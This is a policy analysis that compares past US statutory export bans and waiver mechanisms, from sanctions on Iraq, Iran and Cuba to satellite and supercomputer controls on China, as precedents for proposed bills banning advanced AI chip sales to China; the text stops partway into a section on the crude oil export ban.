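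Presidents have often timed these decisions to suit their diplomacy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism*, President George W. Bush's certification for North Korea appeared on 26 June 2008, but the State Department did not remove the country from the list until 11 October, after more bargaining over nuclear inspections. The first Trump administration put North Korea back on the list in 2017. Cuba came off the list in 2015, when Obama was restoring diplomatic relations, and was put back on in January 2021.

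If Congress had built the chip ban this way, an administration that wanted to allow the sale of 10,000 Blackwells to Shanghai could lift the ban by removing China from the list, without having to defend that sale. The chip bills prevent this by naming China in the statute. The closest equivalent in S. 4456 is BIS's power to raise the technical thresholds once the freeze on them ends.

### Iraq

In the Iraq Sanctions Act of November 1990, Congress itself declared that Iraq had repeatedly supported terrorism and ordered full enforcement of section 40 against it. A Secretary of State therefore could not lift these sanctions simply by withdrawing his own finding. The act appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Unusual and extraordinary threat; declaration of national emergency; exercise of Presidential authorities* (1997).

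The act also covered commercial technology. It required officials to ban exports to Iraq of any item on the Commerce Department's control list, which included dual-use goods. This coverage makes the act a much closer precedent for the chip bills than section 40 is.

The act had a waiver, but one that was very hard to use. While Saddam Hussein's government remained in power, the President had to certify that Iraq:

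- had substantially improved its respect for human rights;
- was not acquiring or making ballistic missiles or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and was getting rid of those it had;
- did not support terrorism;
- was in substantial compliance with international law, including seven named treaties.

The president also had to determine that a waiver was essential to the national interest, and then wait 60 days. If Iraq got new leaders, he could issue a waiver 30 days after certifying that they had given credible assurances on similar points.

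Even the American invasion of 2003 did not fully meet these terms. Hussein's government fell in April, but Iraq had no new government to give the assurances. In that month's war-funding law, Congress let the President suspend the act, and Bush did so in May.

Another clause of the 1990 act barred the use of federal money to approve supercomputer exports to any country whose government or officials the President found to be helping Iraq build rockets or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The act's waiver did not cover this clause, so it closely resembled the Blackwell ban, except that the President could avoid triggering it by never making the finding.

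The Iraq act probably cost American exporters little. President George H. W. Bush had already stopped nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. The Blackwell ban would likewise prohibit by law exports that the executive already refuses to allow. But the United Nations Security Council had ordered every member country to embargo Iraq, so American companies were not losing sales to foreign competitors that could trade there legally. China has a veto on the Council, so it could block a similar embargo on selling it chips.

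### The same ban for Iran, with an easier waiver

Two years later, Congress extended the main Iraq export bans to Iran, including the one on dual-use goods. The *Iran-Iraq Arms Non-Proliferation Act of 1992* applies the bans to Iran "to the same extent and in the same manner" as to Iraq. Congress passed the act as part of the annual defense bill, and the chip bills' sponsors are now trying to pass theirs the same way.

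A waiver for Iran, by contrast, does not require the country to change its behaviour. The President need only report to four committees, with a detailed rationale, that the waiver is essential to the national interest, and then wait 15 days. The State Department used this power in December 2009 so that companies such as Google and Microsoft could offer Iranians free e-mail and messaging software, arguing that the software would help information flow freely to them.

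If Congress attached the Iran waiver to the Blackwell ban, a President who wanted to trade 10,000 chips for Chinese rare earths could tell the committees that the minerals were essential to the national interest and let BIS license the shipment 15 days later. If Congress attached the Iraq waiver instead, he would have to certify, among other things, that China was making no ballistic missiles or nuclear weapons, which he could not honestly do.

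The licensing of Iranian oil in 2026 shows how quickly a President can use the flexibility Congress leaves him. On 22 June, under a memorandum with Iran on ending their war, the Treasury authorised sales of Iranian oil for two months. It revoked the licence 15 days later as the conflict widened again. A 2015 law requires the President to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran and forbids him to relax statutory sanctions during a 30-day review. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members complained that the administration had not submitted the memorandum. Vice President Vance replied that, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, the deal did not need congressional approval. These sanctions restrict purchases from Iran rather than exports to it, but an administration could similarly argue that a chip sale does not trigger a duty to notify Congress.

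### Crowd-control equipment for the Hong Kong police

During mass protests in Hong Kong, Congress passed *Public Law 116-77* (2019), which required the President to prohibit licences for exporting certain equipment to the Hong Kong police, including tear gas, rubber bullets, water cannons, handcuffs and tasers. The Senate approved it on 19 November and the House the next day. Congress had already restricted exports of police equipment to mainland China in the sanctions it imposed in 1990, after the Tiananmen killings.

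Congress named the buyer in the statute, so no official had to decide whether Hong Kong qualified. The President could still allow a licence by certifying to three committees, 30 days in advance, that the exports were important to American interests and foreign policy goals. The certification had to explain how the exports would serve them. The ban was to expire after one year unless Congress extended it.

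The law does not itself require a licence, so it would not have stopped a company from shipping handcuffs to the police if BIS's rules had allowed the shipment without one.

Of these laws, this one's destination is most like that of the chip bills, but far less was at stake. No American industry depended on selling pepper spray to one police force, and buying handcuffs elsewhere could do little to make up for a trade deal China had lost. The law is better evidence that Congress will target China by statute than that it will keep an expensive ban in place.

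### How Presidents relaxed the Cuba embargo

The United States has embargoed Cuba since the early 1960s, but for more than three decades the embargo rested largely on regulations that Presidents could change. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to a Cuban exile group from Miami. Congress responded by writing the embargo into law in the LIBERTAD Act, often called Helms-Burton, which President Clinton signed on 12 March. Under the Act, the President may begin to suspend the embargo only after determining that a transition government, which cannot include Fidel or Raúl Castro, is in power in Cuba. He must end the embargo once he determines that Cuba has a democratically elected government.

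Presidents have loosened and tightened the restrictions on Cuba without new legislation, even though the statute appears to bar a President from lifting the ban for reasons of his own. In 1999 Clinton widened cultural and educational travel and allowed more money transfers to Cubans. Obama went much further. From 2015 his administration let Americans travel for a dozen approved purposes without applying for individual licences, and BIS created a licence exception for goods such as building materials and tools for private Cuban businesses. Scheduled American flights to Cuba resumed in 2016. President Trump later reversed many of these changes.

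They could do this because Congress had codified the power to make exceptions along with the ban. The act preserves the embargo as it stood on 1 March 1996, including all the restrictions in the Treasury's Cuban regulations. On that date, the regulations prohibited transactions "except as specifically authorized by the Secretary of the Treasury", by licences or other means. The Treasury could therefore say that it was applying the 1996 rules when it authorised a new kind of trip to Havana.

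Supporters of the embargo objected that this reading let Presidents undo much of a law meant to bind them. The objection had merit, because the conditions about a transition government would be pointless if the Treasury could license everything. Obama, however, left most ordinary trade with Cuba illegal and asked Congress to repeal the embargo.

Congress used tighter wording in two other Cuba laws. A 1992 statute says that "no license may be issued" for trade with Cuba by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. That trade had been worth about $700 million a year, mostly in food. The President can waive the clause only if Cuba moves to democracy, which makes it the closest of these precedents to a ban on licensing commercial goods with no waiver. Because the clause applied to businesses in Canada and Britain, both countries ordered companies on their territory not to comply. A 2000 statute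 forbids officials to authorise travel to Cuba for tourism. In 2022 a federal judge in Miami held that four cruise lines had violated that ban, even though they had relied on Treasury licences. Later appeals in the case were decided on a separate question about property rights.

The phrase "shall deny all licenses" in S. 4456 resembles the 1992 wording, not that of the 1996 LIBERTAD Act. But Senator Banks's office described the Senate's measure as extending current policy. If the final defense bill only kept BIS's existing rules in force, it would repeat the LIBERTAD Act's problem. BIS could make an exception to its presumption of denial, license the 10,000 chips for Shanghai and say it was following the rules Congress had preserved.

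### The waivers compared

| Law | What the President must find | Wait after notifying Congress | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AECA section 40 | The transaction is essential to national security interests | 15 days | Protective gear for Syrian opposition groups, 2013 |
| Iraq Sanctions Act, 1990 | Iraq has changed its conduct, or has new leaders who promise to | 60 or 30 days | None known; Bush used a separate power in 2003 |
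| Iran-Iraq Act, 1992, as applied to Iran | A waiver is essential to the national interest | 15 days | Free internet software, 2009 |
| Hong Kong police ban, 2019 | The exports are important to national interests and foreign policy goals | 30 days | None known |
| LIBERTAD Act, 1996 | Cuba has a transition government | None set, but he must consult Congress | None; Presidents relied on licences |

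The words "essential" and "important" constrain the President less than they seem to, because both leave the President to judge American interests, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments. The Iraq and Cuba laws depend instead on what a foreign government has done, which members of Congress and journalists can check. A chip ban with a waiver like the one in the Iran law would work much like a presumption of denial, except that the President would have to explain each exception to Congress. A ban with a waiver like the one in the Iraq law would in practice allow no exceptions.

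### When a ban hurts American exporters

When Congress acted, American companies either sold little to these countries or had already stopped selling to them. China, by contrast, bought more than $140 billion of American goods in 2024. Sanctions on India and Pakistan are a better guide to what happens when a strict law interrupts valuable trade.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998. Section 102 of the Arms Export Control Act required sanctions on any country that did so without being a recognised nuclear-weapon state, including limits on technology exports and an end to most government credit. Congress had given the President no power to waive the sanctions on his own after a test. They hurt wheat farmers in the Pacific Northwest, whose sales to Pakistan depended on American credit guarantees.

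Congress began easing the sanctions almost at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*. On 14 July it exempted certain farm products. In October it let the President waive most of the sanctions for a year, and a year later it removed the time limit. Clinton promptly used the new power to restore farm credits and bank loans for Pakistan. On 22 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help after the attacks of 11 September, Bush lifted all the remaining sanctions imposed on both countries over the tests.

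Farmers also won an exception to the Cuba embargo. The 2000 law that bans tourism to Cuba allows licensed exports of food and medicine there, under the U.S. Code's *State sponsors of international terrorism* provision. By 2008, American food sales to Cuba had reached about $700 million a year.

Chipmakers might find it harder to get such relief. The 1998 sanctions covered many kinds of trade, and farmers could not easily replace Pakistan as a customer. The Blackwell ban would cover one class of product, which Nvidia is not selling to China now and can sell to data centres elsewhere. Pressure on Congress would grow if demand in other countries weakened or if China retaliated against American industries unrelated to chips.

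## Satellite exports to China, 1990 to 2013

Commercial satellites are the closest precedent for AI chips. They are dual-use, Chinese customers wanted to buy them, and Congress overruled an administration that had loosened the controls. American companies also had a lot to lose. Hughes Electronics signed one contract worth $450 million with a consortium that included Chinese state companies.

Satellites, unlike chips, need rockets, and this shaped the dispute over exporting them. China sold launches cheaply, so an American company might send a satellite there for launch even when the satellite's owner was Australian or Swedish. In September 1988, President Reagan agreed to allow such exports. But China had developed its Long March rockets from ballistic missiles, so American engineers who made the rockets more reliable might also make the missiles more reliable.

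### Thirteen waivers

After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on his own authority. Congress reinforced them in February 1990 through section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal 1990 and 1991 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The section suspended seven kinds of dealings with China, including nuclear cooperation and exports of police equipment. Two of the suspensions affected satellites. One covered everything on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of controlled military items, and the other covered any American satellite that China was to launch.

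The President could end a suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so was "in the national interest", a much looser test than the one in section 40 of the AECA. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Clinton issued ten of them. Bush issued the first under an earlier appropriations law because section 902 did not yet exist.

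Presidents could waive the restrictions with little effort. Bush (1992) waived them for six projects at once in *Message to the Congress on Trade With China*, and Clinton (1996) waived them for a satellite called Chinasat in one sentence of *Message to the Congress on Satellite Exports to China*. At first the satellites mostly belonged to foreign companies that only wanted a cheap launch, but Presidents increasingly approved satellites for China's own use.

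Bush refused once, in April 1991, when he allowed China to launch Australian and Swedish satellites but would not let it buy American parts for its own satellite, the Dong Fang Hong 3. A statement in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) gave missile proliferation as the reason. He approved the parts in September 1992, after China promised to follow international limits on missile exports. Section 902 thus worked much like case-by-case licensing, except that it also required the President's signature.

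### Commerce takes over

In 1993, whether a satellite could be exported to China could depend on which department controlled it. The Clinton administration had barred licences for missile technology as a sanction after finding that Chinese companies were shipping missile-related equipment to Pakistan. The State Department argued that the sanctions covered every satellite, while the Commerce Department argued that they covered none. Clinton approved a compromise from the National Security Council that allowed two satellites under Commerce's control to go to China but blocked five under State's.

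Bush had already moved licensing of the less sensitive communications satellites to the Commerce Department in October 1992. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that his department should keep the rest. Clinton reversed that decision in March 1996, and the transfer took effect in November. He still had to waive section 902 for any satellite China was to launch, whichever department issued the licence.

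### Two explosions

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by Hughes. In February 1996 another Long March, carrying a satellite from Loral, a second American manufacturer, crashed into a village. China reported six deaths, though the true number was probably higher. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the Chinese had found and fixed the faults.

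Hughes spent months investigating the first accident and held meetings in China. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in their calculations of the forces on the rocket's nose cone. A single licensing officer at Commerce cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting Defense or State. Commerce maintained that the original export licence already covered all the information in the report.

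After the second accident, Loral led a committee of satellite companies that interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral sent a report to China before consulting the State Department. The company said that the Chinese had found the fault, a bad solder joint, on their own and that its engineers had passed on no significant technology.

The New York Times revealed a criminal investigation of both companies in April 1998. Two months earlier, Clinton had signed a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, although the Justice Department had warned that it could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The waiver was already a scandal by the time a Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the chairman had corruptly influenced the decision.

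In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The Cox Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China rocket know-how without the required licences, and judged that the information had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles.

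The evidence that the companies shared information improperly is strong. Loral settled for $20 million without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty and acknowledged how serious the offences were. The effect on China's missiles is less certain. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles.

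### The law of 1998

Congress acted before the Cox Committee had finished. In May 1998 the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China altogether, in an amendment to the annual defense bill. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban in September but agreed to take satellites away from Commerce. Clinton signed the bill on 17 October, less than two years after his own transfer had taken effect. The satellite provisions, in *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, did four main things:

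- They moved every satellite and related item on the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".
- They required the President to certify, 15 days before any export of missile technology to China, that it would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missiles or rockets.
- They made the Defense Department monitor foreign launches of American satellites at the exporter's expense, and required a State Department licence for American companies to join a crash investigation. Launches by NATO members and other major allies were exempt.
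- They required a justification on 13 points for each waiver of section 902 for a satellite, from the satellite's military features to the jobs the sale would create in each state.

The law supports Khawam's argument that Congress can reverse an administration's export policy, but it is a weaker precedent for mandatory denial because it did not order officials to refuse any licences. Instead, Congress took away the President's power to decide which list satellites belonged on. An equivalent chip law would have put the H200 on the Munitions List and left the State Department free to license it.

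The move made the rules for China much stricter, because section 902 already suspended exports to China of anything on the Munitions List. A spare part for a Chinese satellite now needed a presidential waiver even if no Chinese rocket was involved.

When Clinton signed the bill, he said that he "strongly opposed" the transfer and would have agencies carry it out in line with existing dual-use licensing. His staff reportedly drafted an executive order to keep a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal the State Department's decisions. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned him in December against "direct contravention" of the law. In the plan it sent to Congress the next month, the State Department let Commerce comment on licences but not veto them, and said no executive order was needed.

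### What China lost

SpaceNews reported in December 2012 that no president had sought a waiver since the 1998 law, although the test was still only "the national interest". The 13-point justification added work, but that can hardly explain 14 years without a request. After the scandal, members of Congress were watching for the next waiver, and in July 2001 four senators wrote to President George W. Bush urging him not to grant any. From September 2001, sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan also blocked satellite licences.

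The government turned down Hughes's $450 million contract in February 1999. The Defense and State Departments feared that the Chinese military would use the satellite, which had a 40-foot antenna and powerful beams, while the Commerce Department wanted to approve the export. The refusal came three weeks before satellites moved to the Munitions List, so it did not depend on the new law. Chinasat-8 already had its waiver, but the State Department never approved the export. It held the application until January 2001 and then reportedly returned it without a decision.

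China's commercial launch business collapsed. Its rockets made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years, when the rest of the world made 75. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state enterprise, could still buy a satellite from Hughes, but had it launched from Florida in 2003. China thus lost the launch fees and the contact with American engineers.

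China got satellites elsewhere despite the controls. It launched a domestically built military communications satellite in January 2000, and in 2001 the French company Alcatel agreed to supply parts for a new Chinese satellite designed to last 15 years. In 2007 a Long March rocket launched Chinasat 6B, which the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space had sold as free of American parts subject to arms export rules. Congress also could not undo what Chinese engineers had learned in 1995 and 1996. China reported 28 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and October 2003.

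### What the law cost American companies

The 1998 law's costs came largely from putting satellites for Britain and Japan on the Munitions List along with those for China. The State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), have no *de minimis* exception. A French company that put one $1,000 American connector into a $200 million satellite needed American permission to resell the satellite to anyone abroad. European manufacturers could avoid this by using no American parts, and they advertised such satellites as "ITAR-free".

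American manufacturers' share of world revenue from making satellites fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Other measures show a smaller drop. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) put the decline since 1999 at 20 per cent for all commercial communications satellites, but at 10 per cent for those in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

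The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, compared the orders for geostationary satellites that American and European companies received. The American share fell from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000, which implies that European orders rose from 6 to 16. But 1997 was the American companies' best year, so some decline was likely even without a change in the law.

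A common rival explanation is falling demand. Commercial launches worldwide dropped from 40 in 1998 to 16 in 2001, which would have reduced revenue whatever the export rules were, but does not by itself explain a loss of market share. European companies were also improving their products, and many foreign buyers preferred suppliers from their own countries. None of the studies compared satellite makers under the new rules with similar ones that were not, so these causes cannot be separated using the market figures.

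The 2007 study also asked the companies directly. BIS sent a survey to 274 space companies and business units, and 202 replied. They attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR, or

$2.35 billion ÷ 4 = $588 million a year

Officials had denied fewer than 1 per cent of licence applications in those years, and the companies mainly blamed delay. Officials took more than three months on average to approve agreements to share technical information. Compliance cost the industry another $49 million a year, and the burden was heaviest for small suppliers.

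These are the companies' own estimates, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to estimate high. The industry was also healthy overall. Its workforce had grown by 22 per cent in four years, and exports made up less than a tenth of revenue. SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012) carried a statement from the Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for manufacturers, estimating that they had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009. The annual loss implied by that figure is more than three times the survey's.

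A much broader BIS survey, which collected 3,780 responses by April 2013, suggests that most of the industry was more worried about other things than export controls. Slides by Nelson, a BIS analyst, list the ten most common threats to respondents' long-term survival, which include domestic competition, labour costs and cuts to government programmes but not export controls. Export controls do appear among the problems that were more common at larger companies. Only 26 per cent of respondents had used the export control system.

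American companies probably lost foreign sales because the law caused delays and buyers could turn to ITAR-free competitors, but nobody has reliably measured how many. It is easier to show that the law wasted officials' time. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, reports that in 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partner countries. The department approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and denied or returned 0.3 per cent, or about six.

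The chip bills would avoid most of these costs because their bans do not apply to sales to allies. But the foreign direct product rule gives foreign chipmakers a reason to avoid American tools, much as ITAR gave satellite makers a reason to avoid American parts.

### Repeal, except for China

Attempts to undo the law began in August 2001, when a House committee voted to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department, except for satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets, which would have stayed with the State Department. A second committee struck out the proposal in March 2002, and the full House never voted on it.

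In the defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress told the two departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the Munitions List. In their final report, published in April 2012, the departments noted that satellites and related items were the only dual-use goods that a statute required the government to treat as weapons. The President could ease controls on other dual-use goods as the technology spread. The departments found that treating ordinary communications satellites as weapons brought no noticeable security benefit, because foreign companies sold equivalents, and they asked Congress to return the decision to the President.

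They did not want to relax the rules for China and warned that the change could do so by accident. Section 902 blocked exports of munitions to China and launches on Chinese rockets. If satellite parts were no longer classified as munitions, Section 902 would no longer prevent their sale to a Chinese satellite factory or stop an American owner from transferring a satellite already in orbit to a Chinese company.

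Congress addressed both points in section 1261 of the defense act for fiscal 2013 (*H. R. 4310*, Public Law 112-239). President Obama signed the act on 2 January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The section repealed the 1998 requirement to keep satellites on the Munitions List. To move them off the list, the President had to determine that the change was in the national security interests of the United States and explain any differences from the rules the departments had drafted.

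For China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, the same section prohibits the export, reexport or transfer, "directly or indirectly", of any satellite or related item that moves to Commerce's control. The ban covers those countries' governments and anyone located there or acting for them. It also forbids launching the items from their territory or on their rockets. Satellite exports to any country under a comprehensive American arms embargo face a presumption of denial. Congress set no end date for the ban and kept the rest of the 1998 satellite provisions in force.

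The President may waive the ban case by case, by finding at least 30 days beforehand that a waiver is in the national interest and notifying Congress. The statute requires only that a waiver be in "the national interest", a standard that Presidents had found easy to meet before 1998, although SpaceNews described the test as one of national security interest. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "deeply disappointed and dissatisfied", according to Liang (2013) in *The Insider*.

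Manufacturers then had to wait for new regulations, which the government proposed in May 2013 (Wolf, 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*). The State Department (2014) issued its revised list in May 2014, and most of it took effect on 10 November 2014. By then, American companies had spent more than 15 years under rules that the executive branch had opposed from the start.

Congress made the 1998 change within six months of the first newspaper reports but took 14 years to reverse it. Both measures passed in annual defense bills. The repeal succeeded only after the Defense and State departments had jointly endorsed it, and only with a separate ban that kept China from benefiting. A member of Congress who wanted to allow Blackwell sales to China would have a harder task, because the satellite repeal eased exports to allies and avoided the politically difficult question of exports to China.

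If a chip ban passed in December 2026 and lasted as long as the satellite rule, Congress would repeal it in early 2041. Chips improve much faster than satellites, so a fixed threshold would be badly out of date by then. The main chip bills allow for this by letting officials revise the definition of a banned chip once the initial freeze ends. The 1998 law gave officials no way to take an outdated satellite off the list.

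## Statutory limits on computers, crude oil and fighter aircraft

A year before the satellite law, Congress took a more flexible approach to computers. The defense act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997, set a speed above which sales to some countries needed extra scrutiny, and let the President raise that threshold as computers improved. Clinton and his successor, George W. Bush, raised the threshold 95-fold in just over four years.

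The law required sellers to give notice so that officials could decide whether a sale needed a licence, but it did not ban the sale of any computer.

### Ten days to object

The Clinton administration had loosened computer controls in January 1996 by sorting countries into four tiers. Tier 3, the second strictest, held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could have a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military buyer needed a licence above 2,000. (A single H200, working at 8 bits, performs about a million times as many operations as a 2,000 MTOPS computer.)

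Sellers had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had. In 1997 several computers were exported without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* traces the new law to those sales.

In 1998, an American company that wanted to sell a 3,000 MTOPS server to a university in Beijing had to notify the Secretary of Commerce under section 1211 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. The Secretary had 24 hours to tell the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Any of the five could object in writing within ten days. If nobody objected, the sale could go ahead. A single objection meant the company needed a licence to ship the server, but Commerce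 could still grant one. The notice requirement at first covered computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1998), now BIS. Faster ones already needed a licence.

Section 1213 made Commerce check on every computer above the threshold after delivery. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, warned that his staff would have to do so "in perpetuity". Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, expected the ten-day notices to cause a logjam. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* pointed out that, by Reinsch's figures, companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. But GAO's 1999 report counted 938 proposed exports, or about nine a week even if they had been spread over all of 1998 and 1999.

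To raise the threshold, the President had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days, a period that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. Congress did not have to approve the change, but it could use the time to pass a law against it. The President could also remove a country from the list after 120 days, but not China or Russia, because the law barred the removal of nuclear-weapon states outside NATO.

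### From 2,000 to 190,000

Clinton first used this power in July 1999. His officials had concluded that 6,500 MTOPS computers were too widely sold for the government to control, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). More increases soon followed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) lists several of them. The table shows the increases up to 2006, when the unit changed, and the one in 2023.

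| Report to Congress | New notice threshold | In force from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 23 January 2000 |
| 15 February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | August 2000 |
| 30 August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 26 February 2001 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 20 March 2001 |
| 28 December 2001 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2002 |
| 3 February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 24 April 2006 |
| 13 January 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 | 14 March 2023 |

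In less than three years, ordinary desktop computers could exceed the original limit, which Congress had meant for high-performance computers. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

The long wait made the lag worse. When Clinton reported the 85,000 MTOPS threshold on his last full day in office, sellers still had to give notice for any computer above 12,500 MTOPS, because the 28,000 threshold he had reported in August had not yet taken effect. The 28,000 threshold took effect on 26 February and lasted 22 days.

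The March 2001 change also ended the notices. The administration had set the notice threshold at the speed above which sellers already needed a licence, so no sale required only a notice. The ten-day system had run for about three years, and the executive branch had made it redundant without asking Congress to repeal it.

In fiscal 2001 officials approved 32 licence applications to export computers, refused one and returned 39 without a decision, mostly because the sale required no licence. The Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains that controls are easy to enforce on the most advanced models, which a few companies make in small numbers, and hard to enforce on machines built for the mass market.

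### What the auditors found

Each presidential report had to cover whether foreign sellers offered computers of the new speed, every potential military use for those computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO found the first report incomplete in November 1999 and later reports incomplete in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

The report of August 2000 covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers below the new threshold. It did not assess how any of those uses would affect American security if Russia or China could pursue them. Defense officials had drawn on a 1998 study because they lacked the resources to do their own. The researchers on that study had asked the government which countries were able to use such computers for weapons work, and had received few answers.

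GAO also objected to controlling computers one machine at a time. Engineers could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, already had a cluster. The objection applies with more force to AI chips, because companies train large models on thousands of chips linked together. Measured by total processing performance, an order of 10,000 H200s is worth about 4,400 B200s:

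10,000 × 15,832 ÷ 36,000 = 4,398

The H200s would take more space and electricity, but a limit on each chip does not restrict the total.

In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO criticised Bush for raising the threshold too soon. Bush's report had predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors, a new Intel design, would be widely available early that year and would run at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers listed in Bush's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Officials had relied on the computer industry, which wanted the increase, and had not done their own study of foreign supply. Demand was also small. In 2001 companies applied for just 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and officials approved 15 of them, including six for China.

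In its 2000 report, GAO argued that clusters had made the limits ineffective, but in its 2002 report it argued that a higher limit would give China machines it had trouble building for itself. Both can be true, since clusters were easy to assemble but hard to run. The executive branch was also split over clusters. The State Department thought they had made it impossible to control fast computers, while a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine.

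The Commerce Department also had trouble with checks after delivery. In January 2002 it still had more than 700 to complete in China, where the Chinese government decided when they could take place.

The thresholds rose despite this criticism. Under the law, the waiting period began when the President submitted a report, and nobody had the power to reject a poor one. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that defense officials eventually called listing every military use impractical. GAO replied that the President's report did not indicate that the administration had asked Congress to drop the requirement.

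### A measure that wore out

MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not measure how quickly a machine fetched data from memory. It also counted "short word" operations, arithmetic on numbers with few binary digits. Cheap personal computers had gained special circuits for such arithmetic to handle sound and video. Counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

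In July 2002 the Secretary of Commerce, Donald Evans, told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute, but Congress never made that change. Instead, in February 2006, Bush used his power to adjust the old threshold and notified Congress that the new "level" would be 0.75 weighted teraflops. The law still refers to MTOPS. This was a generous reading of the statute, but exporters gained from the new threshold and had little reason to sue.

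The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. BIS gave vector processors more weight because they were better at some important military calculations. A computer that performs 2 trillion operations a second scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 with ordinary processors, below the 2006 threshold, but 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 with vector processors.

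This formula suited the weapons simulations of 2006 but misses AI, which runs mostly on the short arithmetic that BIS had taken out. Nvidia lists only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second for a set of eight B300s, a later Blackwell model. Even at the higher weight, all eight together score

10 × 0.9 = 9 weighted teraflops

against a threshold of 70. BIS catches such chips only because it wrote a separate entry for them, 3A090, with a measure that counts short arithmetic.

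TPP could become outdated in the same way, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would lock in the method of calculating it. If the best chips of 2032 are better because of their memory or some new kind of circuit, officials could change the threshold but would still be using the wrong measure.

The computer law is still in force. In 2017 President Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce, who used that delegation in January 2023 to raise the threshold to 70. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) predicted that the increase would not change the number of licence applications, because it only kept pace with the technology. The eCFR's *High performance computers* still requires sellers to report when they ship computers above the threshold to Tier 3 countries.

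### Crude oil

The oil ban did not have this problem, because crude oil changes little from decade to decade, but the oil market did change. In December 1975, two years after an Arab oil embargo caused fuel shortages, Congress told the President to prohibit exports of American crude oil and natural gas. He could exempt exports that he found consistent with the national interest and the purposes of the act (U.S. Code, 2013).

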